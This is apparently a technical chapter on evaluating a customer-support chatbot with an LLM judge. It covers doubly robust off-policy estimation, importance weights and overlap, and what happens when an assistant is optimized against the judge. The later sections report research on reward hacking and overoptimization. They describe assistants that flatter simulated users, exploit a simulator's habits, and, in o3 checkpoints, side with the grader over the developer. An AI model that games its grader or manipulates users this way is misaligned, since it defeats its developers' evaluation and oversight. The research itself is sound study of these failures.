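It may seem more economical to label turns. One hundred six-turn sessions contain 600 turns, and 600 labels look like more evidence than 100. But the judge's errors within a session are correlated, like those of the panels of judges discussed earlier. If the correlation between any two turns is 0.5, the same formula makes the 600 turns worth about

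600 / (1 + 5 × 0.5) ≈ 171

independent ones. An interval that treated all 600 as independent would be a little over half as wide as it should be.

Drawing turns at random also gives long sessions too much weight. A 12-turn session has twice as many chances to be selected as a six-turn one, and long sessions are often the ones where the assistant struggled. The company would therefore overstate the failure rate, perhaps more for π₁, because its questions make sessions longer. The outcome, whether the customer's connection works afterwards, also applies to the whole session rather than to any one turn.

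The bootstrap should likewise resample whole sessions. If both versions handled the same scenarios, it should resample scenarios and keep the two sessions from each together. A difficult fault lowers both versions' results, so much of its effect cancels in the difference between them. If several sessions come from one customer returning with the same fault, the bootstrap should resample customers instead, or the company will count one problem as several independent ones.

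## Combining the judge with logged sessions: doubly robust estimation

The help desk's 10,000 recorded outcomes all come from π₀'s sessions, and the judge's average error on those sessions may differ from its average error on π₁'s. A doubly robust estimator can still use these outcomes by weighting the judge's error on each logged session according to how likely π₁ would have been to produce that session.

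### Weighting the judge's errors

The method is easiest to follow for an assistant that sends only one reply. In the invented example below, replies are either brief or long, and the judge predicts each reply's chance of solving the user's problem.

| | Brief replies | Long replies |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the old version's replies | 80% | 20% |
| Share of the new version's replies | 20% | 80% |
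| Solved in fact | 70% | 50% |
| Solved, as the judge predicts | 70% | 80% |

The new version solves 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.54 of problems, while the old one solves 0.66. The judge's predictions for the new version average 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.78, so a team that relied on the judge alone would release the worse assistant.

In the log, the judge's scores are accurate for brief replies and 0.30 too high for long ones. Long replies make up 20% of the old version's replies, so the average error is 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06. Subtracting this from the new version's score gives 0.72, which still puts the new version ahead. The correction is too small because long replies are rare in the log and common in the new version.

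An importance weight adjusts for this. It is the candidate's probability of giving a logged reply, divided by the logging policy's:

w = π₁(reply | conversation so far) / π₀(reply | conversation so far)

Here the weight is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for a brief reply and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for a long one. The weighted average error is 0.2 × 4 × 0.30 = 0.24, and 0.78 − 0.24 = 0.54, the true value. Written in general, the doubly robust estimate is

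V(π₁) ≈ average of f over π₁'s replies + average of w × (Y − f) over logged replies,

where f is the judge's prediction, already converted to the scale of the outcome Y. With every weight set to 1, this becomes prediction-powered inference with labels from the wrong policy.

### Why one good part is enough

If the judge's predictions are right for each kind of reply, Y − f averages zero for each kind. The second term then averages zero whatever the weights are, and the first term is already correct.

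If the weights are right, the estimate is correct on average even when the judge's scores are wrong. The old version gives a particular reply with probability π₀, and multiplying by the weight π₁/π₀ gives π₁, the new version's probability of giving that reply. The weighted average of the judge's errors over the log therefore equals, in expectation, its average error on the new version's replies. Adding this average to the judge's estimate corrects for that error.

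When the judge's scores and the weights are both wrong, their errors multiply. If the team mistakenly uses a weight of 2 for long replies, the correction shrinks to 0.12 and the estimate is 0.66, which is 0.12 too high. If the judge had been only 0.03 too high on long replies, the same wrong weight would have left an error of 0.012.

With correct weights, the team could also drop the judge and average w × Y over the log, which again gives 0.54 but with more noise. With 10,000 logged replies, the standard error in this example is about 0.012 without the judge and 0.010 with it. A perfectly accurate judge would lower it only to 0.009, because a single yes/no outcome is unpredictable even when its probability is known exactly.

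Jiang and Li (2015) point out in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that neither the candidate nor the predictions may depend on the data used for the correction. If the help desk tuned π₁ or calibrated its judge on part of the log, it should calculate the weighted errors on another part. The method also assumes that the same text leads to the same outcome whichever assistant wrote it, so it would miss any harm from slower replies.

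### When the log lacks the candidate's replies

Overlap is the extent to which the logging policy produced the kinds of sessions that the candidate would produce. If the old version in the example had never written a long reply, the log would contain no error to correct, and the estimate would stay at 0.78.

With enough overlap, the weights average about 1 over the log, so an average well below 1 is a sign of too little overlap. Here every logged reply is brief and has a weight of 0.2, so the average is 0.2, and 80% of what the candidate writes has no counterpart in the data. The same problem arises if π₀ always gives its single most likely reply, because a candidate that would answer differently at some point has no overlap with π₀ there.

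Very weak overlap looks much the same in a finite sample. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) proves that if nearly all the logged weights are close to zero, the correction almost vanishes and the estimate keeps most of the judge's bias. The team would therefore usually see a stable, plausible estimate that is wrong, though occasionally the log would include a reply with an enormous weight and the estimate would jump.

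### From one reply to a whole session

For a session of several turns, the weight is a product. The customer's probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel, so only the replies count:

w = w₁ × w₂ × … × w_T,

where wₜ is the ratio of π₁'s and π₀'s probabilities for the reply at turn t.

The most direct extension averages the judge's predictions over complete sessions between π₁ and simulated customers, then adds the weighted errors from complete logged sessions. These errors correct only the judge, so any bias from the simulated customers remains in the estimate. If the simulated customers are so patient that the judge's average rises by 5 points, the final estimate is 5 points too high, however good the weights are.

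Jiang and Li derived a form that needs no simulated customer. It works backwards through each logged session:

1. Start with the recorded outcome, D_{T+1} = Y.
2. At each turn t, from the last to the first, calculate Dₜ = V̂ₜ + wₜ × (D_{t+1} − Q̂ₜ).
3. Average D₁ over all the logged sessions.

Q̂ₜ is the predicted final outcome given the conversation so far and the logged reply. V̂ₜ is the average of the same prediction over the replies π₁ might give instead. To calculate V̂ₜ, the team shows π₁ the logged conversation up to the customer's tth message, samples a few replies and has the judge make a prediction for each. Real customers wrote all the customer messages in the calculation, each in response to the text above it.

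In an invented two-turn session, the problem was solved, so Y = 1. At the second turn, the judge's prediction is 0.65 with the logged reply and averages 0.70 with π₁'s replies, and the logged reply is twice as likely under π₁. Then D₂ = 0.70 + 2 × (1 − 0.65) = 1.40. At the first turn, the corresponding predictions are 0.50 and 0.60, and the logged reply is half as likely under π₁, so D₁ = 0.60 + 0.5 × (1.40 − 0.50) = 1.05. A single session can give a value above 1, which is impossible for a solved rate. Only the average of D₁ over many sessions estimates π₁'s solved rate.

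The judge now predicts from a partial transcript whether the customer's problem will eventually be solved, assuming that π₁ handles all the remaining turns, instead of grading a finished conversation. After one exchange, for example, it may have to predict this from a complaint about a slow connection and a question about which devices are affected. The critics that Lubis and colleagues trained make this kind of prediction, but a judge prompted to rate the quality of a reply does not. It could give a good question and a good final answer the same score, even though they imply very different chances of success.

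The estimate is still right on average if either the predictions or the weights are right. But according to Jiang and Li's variance formula, even a judge with perfect predictions removes only the noise from π₀'s choice of replies. The customer's reactions and the final outcome still vary, and the formula multiplies that variation by the squared weights of the turns before it. Jiang and Li also prove that the estimator's variance matches a theoretical lower bound in certain scenarios, so a cleverer estimator won't always reduce it further.

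They also describe a variant that uses a model of how customers respond to reduce the noise from their reactions. The variant's bias can be as large as the model's worst error multiplied by the number of turns. With outcomes between 0 and 1 and a worst error of 0.1, the limit for a six-turn session is 0.6, which is too loose to be of much use.

### How quickly the weights collapse

The average squared weight, or second moment, shows how much information the log holds about π₁. It equals 1 when the policies are identical. If it is M, a weighted average over n logged sessions is about as precise as an equally weighted average over n/M sessions. Evaluators call n/M the effective sample size and estimate it from the data as (Σw)²/Σw².

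Suppose π₀ asks a diagnostic question in half its replies and π₁ does so in 85%. If that were their only difference, the second moment for one turn would be 0.85²/0.5 + 0.15²/0.5, or about 1.5. If the turns are independent, the second moments multiply.

| Turns | Second moment of the session's weight | What 10,000 logged sessions are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 6,667 |
| 6 | 11.4 | 878 |
| 10 | 57.7 | 173 |
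| 20 | 3,325 | 3 |

A larger difference between the policies reduces the effective sample size much more. In the brief-and-long example, the second moment is 3.25 for a single reply, so over six turns the effective sample size of 10,000 sessions would be about 8.

Even this is optimistic, because language models generate text one token at a time rather than choosing between two kinds of reply. Two versions that give the same advice in different words can assign very different probabilities to a given text. Suppose the second moment is only 1.02 per token. It is then 4.9 for an 80-token reply and over 13,000 for six such replies, so the help desk's entire log would be worth less than one session.

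*Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) extends Jiang and Li's estimator and introduces a way to blend weighted estimates with estimates from a model of the environment. The resulting estimates often had errors orders of magnitude smaller than those of earlier methods. For a conversation, blending would mean relying more on the judge or a simulated customer where the weights have become useless. This reduces the noise, but the estimate then depends on predictions that we can no longer check against the log.

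ENIGMA avoids multiplying turn weights by learning how much more common a situation is under the candidate than in the logged sessions. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) combines such ratios with predicted values, so that the estimate is accurate if either the ratios or the predictions are accurate. In many control problems, different paths lead to the same situation, which keeps the ratios moderate. In a conversation, the situation is the entire history, so only one path leads to it. The exact ratio is therefore still the product of the turn weights, and any improvement has to come from a network that gives similar histories similar ratios.

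### Fresh replies compared with logged ones

Landesberg and Narayan expected doubly robust methods to perform best in their comparison of estimators on Chatbot Arena prompts. They ran 13 estimators on five policies, varying the number of prompts and the share with trusted labels. For each method, the table gives the better result of two versions, one with reply length in the calibration and one without. Guessing would rank 50% of pairs correctly.

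| Method | Policy pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Calibrated judge on fresh replies | 94.4% |
| Doubly robust, smoothed weights | 94.1% |
| Doubly robust, raw weights | 79.1% |
| Logged replies only, smoothed weights | 47.1% |
| Logged replies only, self-normalized weights | 38.3% |

Self-normalized weighting divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of replies. This keeps the estimate within the range of the outcomes, but the method still did worse than guessing. For the three candidates that differed from the old policy, the effective sample size was below 1% of the log.

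Smoothing replaces each raw weight with one that depends on the judge's score. This raised the effective sample size to between 82% and 95%, but the rankings were still no better than guesses, even though the typical error was only about 0.025. The nearly equal weights probably gave every candidate about the same estimate, the old policy's value. That would keep the typical error small because three of the four candidates were about as good as the old policy, and the error calculation left out the fourth, which was deliberately unhelpful.

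Landesberg and Narayan explain the failure with a lower bound on the standard error. Call a reply typical of the candidate if the candidate finds its wording about as predictable as its own. They set the cut-off so that a share α = 0.9 of the candidate's own replies qualify. If β is the share of logged replies that qualify, then

standard error ≥ σ × (α/√β) × √(1 + χ²) / √n,

where σ is the smallest standard deviation of the outcome for any typical reply, and χ² measures how differently the two policies distribute their replies among the typical ones. The proof takes three steps. The variance of w × Y is at least the average of w² times the variance of the outcome for a given reply. Counting only typical replies can only make that average smaller. Among typical replies, the average of w² works out at (α²/β)(1 + χ²).

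The bound also applies to the correction term of a doubly robust estimator that uses logged outcomes. Subtracting the judge's prediction doesn't change how much the outcome varies for a given reply, so a better judge can't lower the bound.

The share β was 80% for a second run of the old model and between 19% and 49% for the other three candidates, for which the bound's multiplier was 24 to 61. Most of that multiplier must come from the mismatch among typical replies, because α/√β is only about 2.1 even when β is 19%. The candidate with the largest multiplier also had the highest β of the three. Landesberg and Narayan instead attribute the large multipliers mainly to the log rarely containing typical replies, but their own figures don't support this.

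The probabilities were unreliable too. To get them, Landesberg and Narayan fed existing replies back into each model and recorded the probability of every token. A second run of the same model with the same prompt should have had an effective sample size near 100%, but it had 26%. To see whether better probabilities would solve the problem, they simulated texts of 25 to 400 tokens with exact weights. For medium and large differences between policies, β fell from over 0.8 to below 0.01 as the texts grew longer. The error of the weighted estimate grew by a factor of 20 to 50, while the error of the fresh-reply estimate stayed at about 0.01.

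They recommend using fresh replies unless β is at least 0.70, a threshold they chose for about 5,000 prompts and differences of about 0.02. The case for fresh replies is strong for chatbots. The near tie between 94.4% and 94.1% is weaker evidence against the doubly robust method, because the correction in this experiment used the difference between two versions of the judge's calibrated score instead of logged outcomes. That difference is small by design, so the method could add almost nothing. The help desk would correct the judge with 10,000 real outcomes, and this experiment doesn't show how much they would help if the overlap were good.

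### Matching replies by meaning

Xiang and colleagues try to keep the correction without using probabilities. Their method, OTROPE, represents each prompt and reply as a point in an embedding space, where texts with similar meanings lie close together. It then weights the labelled old replies so that, as a group, they lie as close as possible to the candidate's replies. OTROPE measures closeness by optimal transport, the least total distance that one group's weight must move to turn that group into the other.

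Without the smoothing used to speed up the calculation, this method matches each of the candidate's replies to the nearest labelled reply, and a labelled reply's weight is its share of the matches. In the brief-and-long example, 80% of the new version's replies are long and would match long replies in the log. The judge's errors on long replies would get 80% of the weight, the correction would be 0.24, and the estimate would again be 0.54, without the need to calculate any probabilities.

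With enough data, the estimate becomes accurate if the judge also becomes accurate, or if the old replies cover the same regions of the embedding space as the candidate's and the judge's error changes gradually from one point to the next. This gradual change is doubtful for a help desk. Replies that quote £40 and £60 for a router have almost the same embedding, but if the judge overlooks prices, its errors on them are very different.

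Convergence may also be slow, because part of the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of labels and d is the effective number of dimensions in which the replies vary. If d is 10, halving that part takes 1,024 times as many labels. The researchers therefore compress the embeddings first.

They tested OTROPE on human preferences from Chatbot Arena. They used labelled replies from some models to estimate how often people would prefer another model's replies to those of a pool of opponents. The prediction was a weighted combination of verdicts from several small judge models. The table shows the average error in the estimated win rate, on a scale from 0 to 1.

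| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting alone | 0.414 | 0.272 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.086 | 0.075 |
| Doubly robust, estimated weights | 0.088 | 0.065 |
| OTROPE | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 as the only judge | 0.153 | 0.228 |

OTROPE also had the lowest average error on RewardBench 2, at 0.066 to 0.103, but its results varied much more between repetitions than the other methods' results did. Removing either half of the method raised the error a great deal. In one setting with 1,600 labels, the error was 0.071 with both halves, 0.256 with only the judges' predictions, and 0.258 with only the matched labels.

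The models' probabilities weren't available, so the researchers trained a classifier to estimate the doubly robust method's weights from the embeddings. When they replaced the embeddings with word counts, the doubly robust error for GPT-4 fell from 0.088 to 0.023, while OTROPE's fell to 0.013. Some of OTROPE's advantage in the table may therefore reflect a poor classifier. With only 800 labels and a majority vote among the judges, the two methods had similar errors, 0.083 for OTROPE and 0.091 for the doubly robust estimate.

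Xiang and colleagues used only single replies and leave conversations to future work. Embedding a whole session instead may not capture whether it succeeded, because a session that ends in a working connection and one that fails at the last step may differ by only a sentence.

### When the raters differ from the users

The log can also misrepresent π₁'s users because of who supplied the outcomes. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, apply the same construction to this problem. Their raters may differ from the eventual users in age or background, may see different conversations, and may stop before giving a rating. The weight for a completed rating is

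(share among users / share among raters) / probability of completing the rating.

Suppose people over 65 make up 30% of the help desk's customers but 10% of its raters, and half of those older raters finish. Each of their completed ratings gets a weight of (0.3/0.1)/0.5 = 6.

For the prediction half, a language model rates each conversation while playing a person with the rater's characteristics. Guerdan and colleagues use these persona ratings as one input to a second model that learns to predict human ratings, then correct its predictions by adding its weighted errors.

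Dividing one estimated quantity by another is unstable when the completion probability is small, so their preferred version learns the combined weight directly. For a group with share s among raters, completion probability p and share t among users, the learned weight β minimizes spβ² − 2tβ. The minimum is at β = t/(sp), which is 6 for the customers over 65.

They tested how often 95% intervals contained the true average rating, across different amounts of mismatch and dropout.

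| Method | Synthetic data | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPI++ | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| Doubly robust, weights from two estimates | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights learned directly | 100% | 93% | 86% |

PPI++ did badly because it assumes that the labelled cases are a random sample of all cases. The preferred method did well, but only DICES, which concerns the safety of chatbot replies, used ratings from people. In PRISM, GPT-5 generated the "human" ratings. In the main tests, the researchers also made the persona ratings by adding controlled errors to the reference ratings. When actual models played the personas on DICES, their ratings matched people's less closely, with correlations from 0.23 for GPT-4o mini to 0.43 for GPT-5. The method's intervals still contained the true average far more often than those of RePPI, a refinement of PPI++.

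Each case was a single exchange taken from a longer conversation. The method also assumes that the recorded characteristics explain who gives a rating and how they rate. If angry customers are more likely to leave a rating and the log doesn't record anger, weighting by age or topic won't correct for it.

### Evidence from whole sessions

Most of these tests used single replies, where the weights are least likely to collapse. The most relevant test on complete conversations evaluated ENIGMA, a method by Jiang and colleagues. It provides evidence for only the weighting half of a doubly robust estimator, because ENIGMA does not predict scores.

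Its accuracy depended on both the amount of logged data and how similar the logged agents were to the candidate. For the casual-chat agents, the average correlation with human scores fell from 0.97 with the full log to 0.91 with half of it and 0.73 with a tenth, which would have been about 260 conversations. Jiang and colleagues also cite an automatic dialogue metric from 2017 whose correlation with human ratings was 0.37 when its training data included the systems under test and 0.13 when it didn't, compared with 0.27 for dialogue length.

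In their health-coaching study, Ozolcer and Bae evaluated each turn separately, using a doubly robust estimate of user satisfaction. They also divided by the estimated chance that a user would rate the turn, much as Guerdan and colleagues do. Each turn had only eight possible actions (four tool options times two reply styles), so the weights stayed moderate, and at most 0.29% of them reached the cap of 50.

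The conclusions were still fragile. A policy of always using a tool had the highest overall score, 0.304, compared with 0.044 for never using one, but the 95% intervals overlapped. Never using a tool did slightly better on the two components reported separately, which were satisfaction and an objective measure based mainly on whether tools worked. The overall ranking therefore depended on how the researchers weighted the components for different users. They also reported that heavy tool use harmed people with low health literacy and high confidence, but they had only seven users spread across four such groups.

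### When logged sessions are worth using

Logged sessions help most when the candidate differs only slightly from the assistant that produced them. If π₁ is the same model as π₀ with a new instruction that applies only to the closing message, the first five weights in a six-turn session are exactly 1, so the session's weight depends only on the last reply. Reweighting the log then loses about as much information as it would for a one-turn assistant.

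They can also help if the policies differ in a few decisions that the company controls. At the help desk, a small program could decide whether the next reply asks a diagnostic question or proposes a fix, and the same language model could write the reply for both versions. For a given decision, the wording would have the same probability under both versions, so the weight would depend only on the decision.

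Suppose π₀ asks a question with probability 0.3 at one such point and π₁ does so with probability 0.7. The second moment of the importance weight is 0.7²/0.3 + 0.3²/0.7, or about 1.76, so 10,000 logged sessions give an effective sample size of about 5,700. With two such decisions in each session, it falls to about 3,200. Either number would be enough for a useful correction to the judge.

For this to work, π₀ has to choose at random, and the company has to record the probability of each choice when it is made. Estimating the probability afterwards adds error. Ozolcer and Bae had to do this, and their estimates for tool choices were off by about 16 percentage points on average. For a whole reply, even an estimate may be impossible, because when Landesberg and Narayan ran their study, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered no way to get the probability of an existing reply from their chat models.

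The help desk's current log has none of these features. π₁ differs from π₀ throughout the session, and nobody recorded the probabilities, so the company should rely on fresh sessions with π₁ and a small labelled sample. It could also start randomizing a few of π₀'s decisions now, within limits its support staff consider safe, to make its next log more useful for evaluating later versions.

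## When the assistant is optimized against the judge

So far, the judge has only measured π₁. A team whose judge can grade thousands of sessions overnight will be tempted to use it to improve π₁ too, by keeping whichever prompt, reply or training update scores highest. But some replies score high because the judge overrated them, so the judge will have overrated more of the selected replies than of ordinary ones.

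### Why selection collects the judge's errors

Suppose a judge's score is a reply's true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Over ordinary replies the judge looks fairly accurate, because its errors average zero and its scores have a correlation of 0.71 with quality.

Now π₁ writes 16 replies to the same message and the team keeps the one with the highest score. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, and the highest of 16 normal draws lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's score therefore averages 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so they also contribute equally to the winner's lead. Its true quality is only 1.25 above average, and the other 1.25 is error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling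 Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule, which for averages of zero is

expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

The selection was still worth doing, since selecting with a perfect judge would have gained only 1.77. But a team that had measured the judge's average error on ordinary replies would have found zero, made no correction and overstated the gain by a factor of two. Converting scores to expected quality would have been more accurate. A reply that scores 2.5 has an expected quality of 1.25 whether or not it was selected, because the selection used only the score. The conversion is no longer reliable once training changes the replies themselves, since the new replies may reach the same score for different reasons.

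Rare, large errors are more dangerous than frequent, small ones. Suppose another judge scores 99% of replies exactly right and the other 1% ten points too high. Its errors still have a standard deviation of about 1.

| Replies to choose from | Winner's average score | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 7.4 | 1.1 |

With 16 replies, this judge does better than the first one because it usually misjudges none of them. With 100, it misjudges at least one 63% of the time, and a misjudged reply then wins even though its quality is usually ordinary. The score more than doubles while true quality falls. With the first judge, true quality would have risen to 1.8.

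Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of a very large one shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if such errors are independent of quality and have sufficiently heavier tails than quality does, the expected quality of replies above a score threshold falls back to the ordinary average as the threshold rises without limit. If the errors have light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, expected quality keeps rising instead. The paper examined two open reward models, whose scores seemed to be light-tailed. A judge that grades from 1 to 10 can't make unlimited errors, so the extreme case can't occur, but a milder version of the one in the table still could.

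### From choosing prompts to reinforcement learning

Choosing among a few prompts is usually the weakest form of optimization against the judge. If the help desk tries five prompts for π₁ and averages the scores of 1,000 sessions for each, random errors nearly cancel. The winning prompt can then benefit only from a bias in the judge that differs between prompts, and there are only five prompts to choose from.

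Best-of-n selection, as in the example with 16 replies, makes a new choice for every message, so it can also exploit scoring errors specific to one reply. Reinforcement learning changes the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely, samples from the changed model, and repeats. Each round builds on the last, so training can produce replies that the original model would almost never have written.

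Researchers often measure how far a policy has moved from the original by its KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two policies assign to the new policy's replies. Gao and colleagues calculate it for best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for n = 16 and only about 10 for n = 60,000. In their experiments, reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence to achieve the same improvement, so KL divergence isn't a fair way to compare the two methods.

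The order can also change with the amount of searching. An automatic optimizer that rewrites a prompt hundreds of times may put more pressure on the judge than a choice between two replies does. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimizer that identified which terms its judge rewarded and made the assistant open every explanation with a stock passage full of them, which raised the score but added no content.

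### Best-of-n with a real judge

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested how much a judge gains by choosing among real replies. The benchmark has 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four replies from Llama models of similar quality. GPT-5 scored every reply from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its choices with reference labels using

recovery = (quality of the judge's choice − quality of a random choice) / (quality of the best reply − quality of a random choice).

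In the example with 16 replies, recovery is 1.25/1.77, or 71%. In the benchmark, recovery was 21.0%, and the judge picked the best of the four replies 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Yet the correlation between scores and labels was 0.47, which many teams would accept.

Most of that correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts led to poor replies from every model, and the judge and the labels agreed on which prompts these were. About 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels lay between prompts. Among replies to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. Similarly, a help-desk judge could recognize that intermittent faults are harder to fix than unplugged cables but be of little use for choosing between two replies about an intermittent fault.

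Ties made the problem worse. The judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both replies the same score in 67% of pairs. When Landesberg had the judge compare replies directly on 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4% and recovery rose from 21% to 61%. But 500 of those pairs included a deliberately unhelpful reply, which is easy to reject. Pairwise judging isn't a dependable fix, because it did worse than scoring each reply separately in a stricter test that used four replies and counted all the text processed.

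Recovery varied widely by judge, from 19% with Llama 3.3 70B to 69% with GPT-5.2 on 500 of the prompts. The reference labels are probably the GPT-5 labels from *Causal Judge Evaluation*, which used the same assistants, so GPT-5.2's lead may partly reflect agreement between related models. In a pilot closer to normal use, one model wrote all the candidates. The correlation was 0.70 but recovery was 2.2%, though the pilot covered only 24 prompts.

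Landesberg's judge was fixed, and nobody trained an assistant against it. The low recovery therefore shows that a judge may offer little useful guidance even before an assistant learns to exploit it.

### Over-optimization curves

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of what happens as optimization pressure increases. Human labels were too expensive for this, so they used labels from a large reward model instead. That model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, most of which they used to train smaller reward models. They then optimized a policy against each small model and tracked how the large model scored the policy's replies.

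The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the large model's score R followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to selections from up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

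Independent, normally distributed errors can't produce this fall in true quality. In the example with 16 replies, true quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. A fall means that the errors have heavier tails or that the replies with the most error are also worse. Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak but didn't prevent the fall.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fitted methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. It measured quality by GPT-4's preferences. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not eliminate the over-optimization, and may have made it worse.

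### What a whole session adds

In both of those studies, the assistant wrote one reply to a fixed message. In a multi-turn conversation, the assistant also influences what the user says next, and the judge uses the user's messages as evidence. An assistant in training can therefore raise its score by changing the user's behaviour without solving more problems. It might flatter a simulated customer into sounding satisfied, invite praise, or steer the conversation towards a question it can answer easily.

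The scoring rule affects which habits training rewards. Training on the mean turn score may favour longer sessions, since easy extra turns raise the mean. Training on the minimum may teach the assistant to end the conversation early, since each extra turn is another chance for the judge to wrongly fail a good reply. These are predictions, and the experiments below don't isolate each habit.

The best evidence from real users comes from Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of a small Qwen assistant in simulated conversations of up to five exchanges. Two language models graded each conversation from 0 to 10, and their average score was the reward. The copies differed only in the simulated user they trained with, which was either a language model prompted to play a user or a model trained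 on real users' messages.

Afterwards, 283 people compared the assistants. The one trained with the role-playing model as its simulated user had earned higher rewards in training, but it won only 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant (plus or minus 4.2 points). The one trained with the more realistic simulated user won 58.1% (plus or minus 3.8). Since the same judges scored both in training, the difference must come from the simulated user. Making the role-playing model larger didn't help, but a larger version of the realistic user produced a better assistant, according to model judges.

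*LOGIGEN* (2026) found that an assistant can learn to exploit a simulated user even when training involves no judge. The assistant was rewarded for leaving a database in the correct state. When the simulated user, played by DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote with little randomness, training reward rose quickly. In tests on retail tasks, the assistant's success stayed high with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user, but with GPT-4.1 it peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. *LOGIGEN* calls this simulator hacking, though the assistant may just have specialized in one user's habits. Making the simulated user more random lowered the training reward, but the assistant's success with GPT-4.1 then held up.

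### Fixed histories and simulated users in training

A team can avoid simulated users by training on logged conversations, with the assistant writing only the next reply. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, compare the two approaches. In training on fixed histories, the assistant never has to recover from its own mistakes. In training with a simulated user it does, but it learns from the wrong reactions if that user is unrealistic. For the second problem, they prove that

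gap between real and simulated value ≤ R × Σ (H − i)δᵢ, for i = 0 to H − 1,

where H is the number of turns, R is the largest possible reward per turn and δᵢ is how far the simulated user's behaviour differs from a real user's at turn i. Early differences count for more because they affect every later turn. If δ is the same at each turn, the sum is 21δ for six turns and 78δ for twelve. A similar bound applies to fixed histories. Both are upper limits, so the actual gap may be much smaller.

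They then trained a small Gemma model on two tasks. They call a simulator "calibrated" if it was trained to imitate example user messages, a sense unrelated to calibrating a judge's scores.

| Training | Document editing (BLEU) | Mathematics (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| Fixed histories | 33.8 | 85.0% |
| Prompted simulated user | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| Calibrated simulated user | 34.6 | 91.5% |

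BLEU measures how closely the wording of the edited document matches a target text. With the prompted user, the assistant became worse at editing than before training, and conversations contained about 60% more text. Wang and colleagues blame simulated users that accept bad edits or reveal the answer too early. Performance in mathematics suffered less, perhaps because an answer is right or wrong however agreeable the user is.

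In editing, the calibrated user's lead over fixed histories was 0.8 points, less than the variation between repeated runs. The calibrated user's example messages came from conversations in which a larger language model played the user, so the experiment doesn't show that the result would hold with people. The rewards were based on comparing the final answer or document with a reference, so a judge's errors didn't affect them.

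### When the score rises and quality falls

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a counselling assistant against a reward model that had learned from psychologists' preferences. They tested it separately on MindEval, the simulated therapy benchmark scored from 1 to 6. The reward rose throughout the 200 training steps, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.39 by the last quarter of training. The score for natural, unrepetitive conversation fell most, from 3.29 to 2.52.

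Some of the changes were easy to see. The share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In a parallel experiment on short stories, nearly every story contained the word "galactic" by the end, whatever the prompt asked for.

In those runs, the assistant wrote one reply to an existing conversation. Baldo and colleagues also had it write up to four replies to a simulated patient and rewarded the average score, to test whether training on whole sessions would be safer, since a reward model could then mark down the fifth "Okay" in a row. MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, and some of the same habits appeared, such as asking several questions at once. No people graded the conversations in either experiment, but scores from two other judges showed the same decline in the single-reply runs.

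A prompted judge can fail in similar ways. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) used a small Qwen model as the judge while training a model to write a person's next message in a conversation. The messages became long and repetitive, with needless reassurance and clarifying questions. The help desk could have the same problem with questions. If π₁ is trained against a judge that gives high scores for diagnostic questions, it may learn to ask them even when the fault is already clear.

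### Assistants that learn what the grader wants

The assistants in these experiments could have picked up rewarded habits without any notion of a judge. A more capable model might instead work out what earns reward from its grader (any automated process that scores the model) and aim for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a test for this.

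They took two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles and papers. In one set, the grader rewards a certain feature and the model's developer wants the opposite. The other set reverses the two. The researchers then gave both copies the same tasks and calculated

grader gap = share of outputs with the feature when the grader wants it − share when the developer wants it.

A model that ignores both parties has a gap near zero, and one that follows the grader has a large positive gap. Training the beliefs into the model, instead of stating them in a prompt, makes it less likely to recognize a test.

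The researchers applied this to several stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. Gaps between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little. The trend was stronger on some evaluations than on others.

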